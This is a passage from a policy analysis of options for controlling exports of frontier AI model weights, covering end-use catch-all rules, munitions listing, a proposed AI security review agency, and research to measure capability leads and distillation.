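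End-use controls can apply to weights without adding them to a control list. WTTL, a trade newsletter, summarizes a proposal by Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf to apply the EAR's existing "catch-all" rules to AI. These rules require a license even for an ordinary item if the exporter knows that it will help someone develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. They do not restrict exports to civilian customers, but they depend on what the exporter knows, and a front company will not reveal its purpose. They also do not help with weights that a developer has published, which are generally outside the EAR.

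State could instead limit munitions status to versions that developers fine-tune for military use. The Munitions List already covers many of these, so State might only need to clarify the rules. This would place very little burden on commercial developers, but it would leave out a general model with strong hacking capabilities. An adversary that obtained the general model's weights could also do the military fine-tuning itself.

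Rasser proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency. It would use one process to evaluate the risks of every developer's frontier models, and it would have new authority designed for emergency remedies. His proposal also includes adequate funding, protections against industry capture, and a way for allies to recognize each other's reviews. An export order can only cut off access, but the agency might order a proportionate fix.

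One objection is that companies or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser replies that the current system is open to capture too, since one company's unverified claims could lead to the shutdown of another's models. He says Amazon's chief executive passed the jailbreak findings to Treasury Secretary Bessent about a day before the order. This is a fair criticism of the June process, but a new agency would not necessarily do better. That would depend on who appointed its leaders, whether it published its reasons and whether a developer could appeal.

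| Option | What it would control | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions listing | Weights, related technical data and help in using the model | State and Defense; Congress through new laws; courts only to a limited extent |
| Temporary 0Y521 entry | Transfers of weights that meet a published description | BIS, with Defense and State; the entry expires unless BIS renews it |
| New permanent weights entry | The same transfers, with possible security conditions | BIS, with other departments reviewing license applications |
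| End-use controls | Transfers that the exporter knows will support certain weapons programs | The exporter first, then BIS investigators |
| Munitions status for military fine-tunes | Versions tied to weapons or military systems | DDTC, using the developer's records and contracts |
| Rasser's review agency | Security risks of frontier models, including their use at home | The agency, under whatever safeguards Congress wrote |

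The Commerce options would not give developers much more protection in court. ECRA exempts most Commerce export decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Anthropic has proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety testing for sufficiently powerful ones. These measures would address distillation, which a rule limited to the transfer of weights cannot do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favor large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

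### The facts in dispute

People who agree on every fact could still disagree about what the government should control. Hoefer distinguishes between regulating only new capabilities and regulating any sensitive capability, even one that other models already have. Anthropic relied on the narrower standard when it defended its models in June. Under the broader standard, a company could not defend its model by showing that open-weight models abroad have the same capability, and far more American models could become munitions.

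If the aim is to control only new capabilities, the length of the American lead matters most. AISI could measure that lead more reliably by testing each new open-weight model on its hardest network as soon as the weights are released. Average scores on general benchmarks are a poor substitute, because an open model can write excellent code and still fail at every difficult exploit.

Researchers could help settle the dispute over distillation by training two groups of identical small models on a stronger model's answers. One group would get only the filtered answers available to the public, and the other would get unfiltered answers. If the first group could then hack nearly as well as the second, controlling the weights alone would offer little protection.

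Companies and intelligence agencies hold most of the other evidence. Developers know how many of their researchers are foreign persons and how many foreign customers returned after July 1. Counterintelligence officials may know whether adversaries mainly steal weights, open accounts under false names or obtain models through sales, the only one of the three that a munitions license would directly govern.
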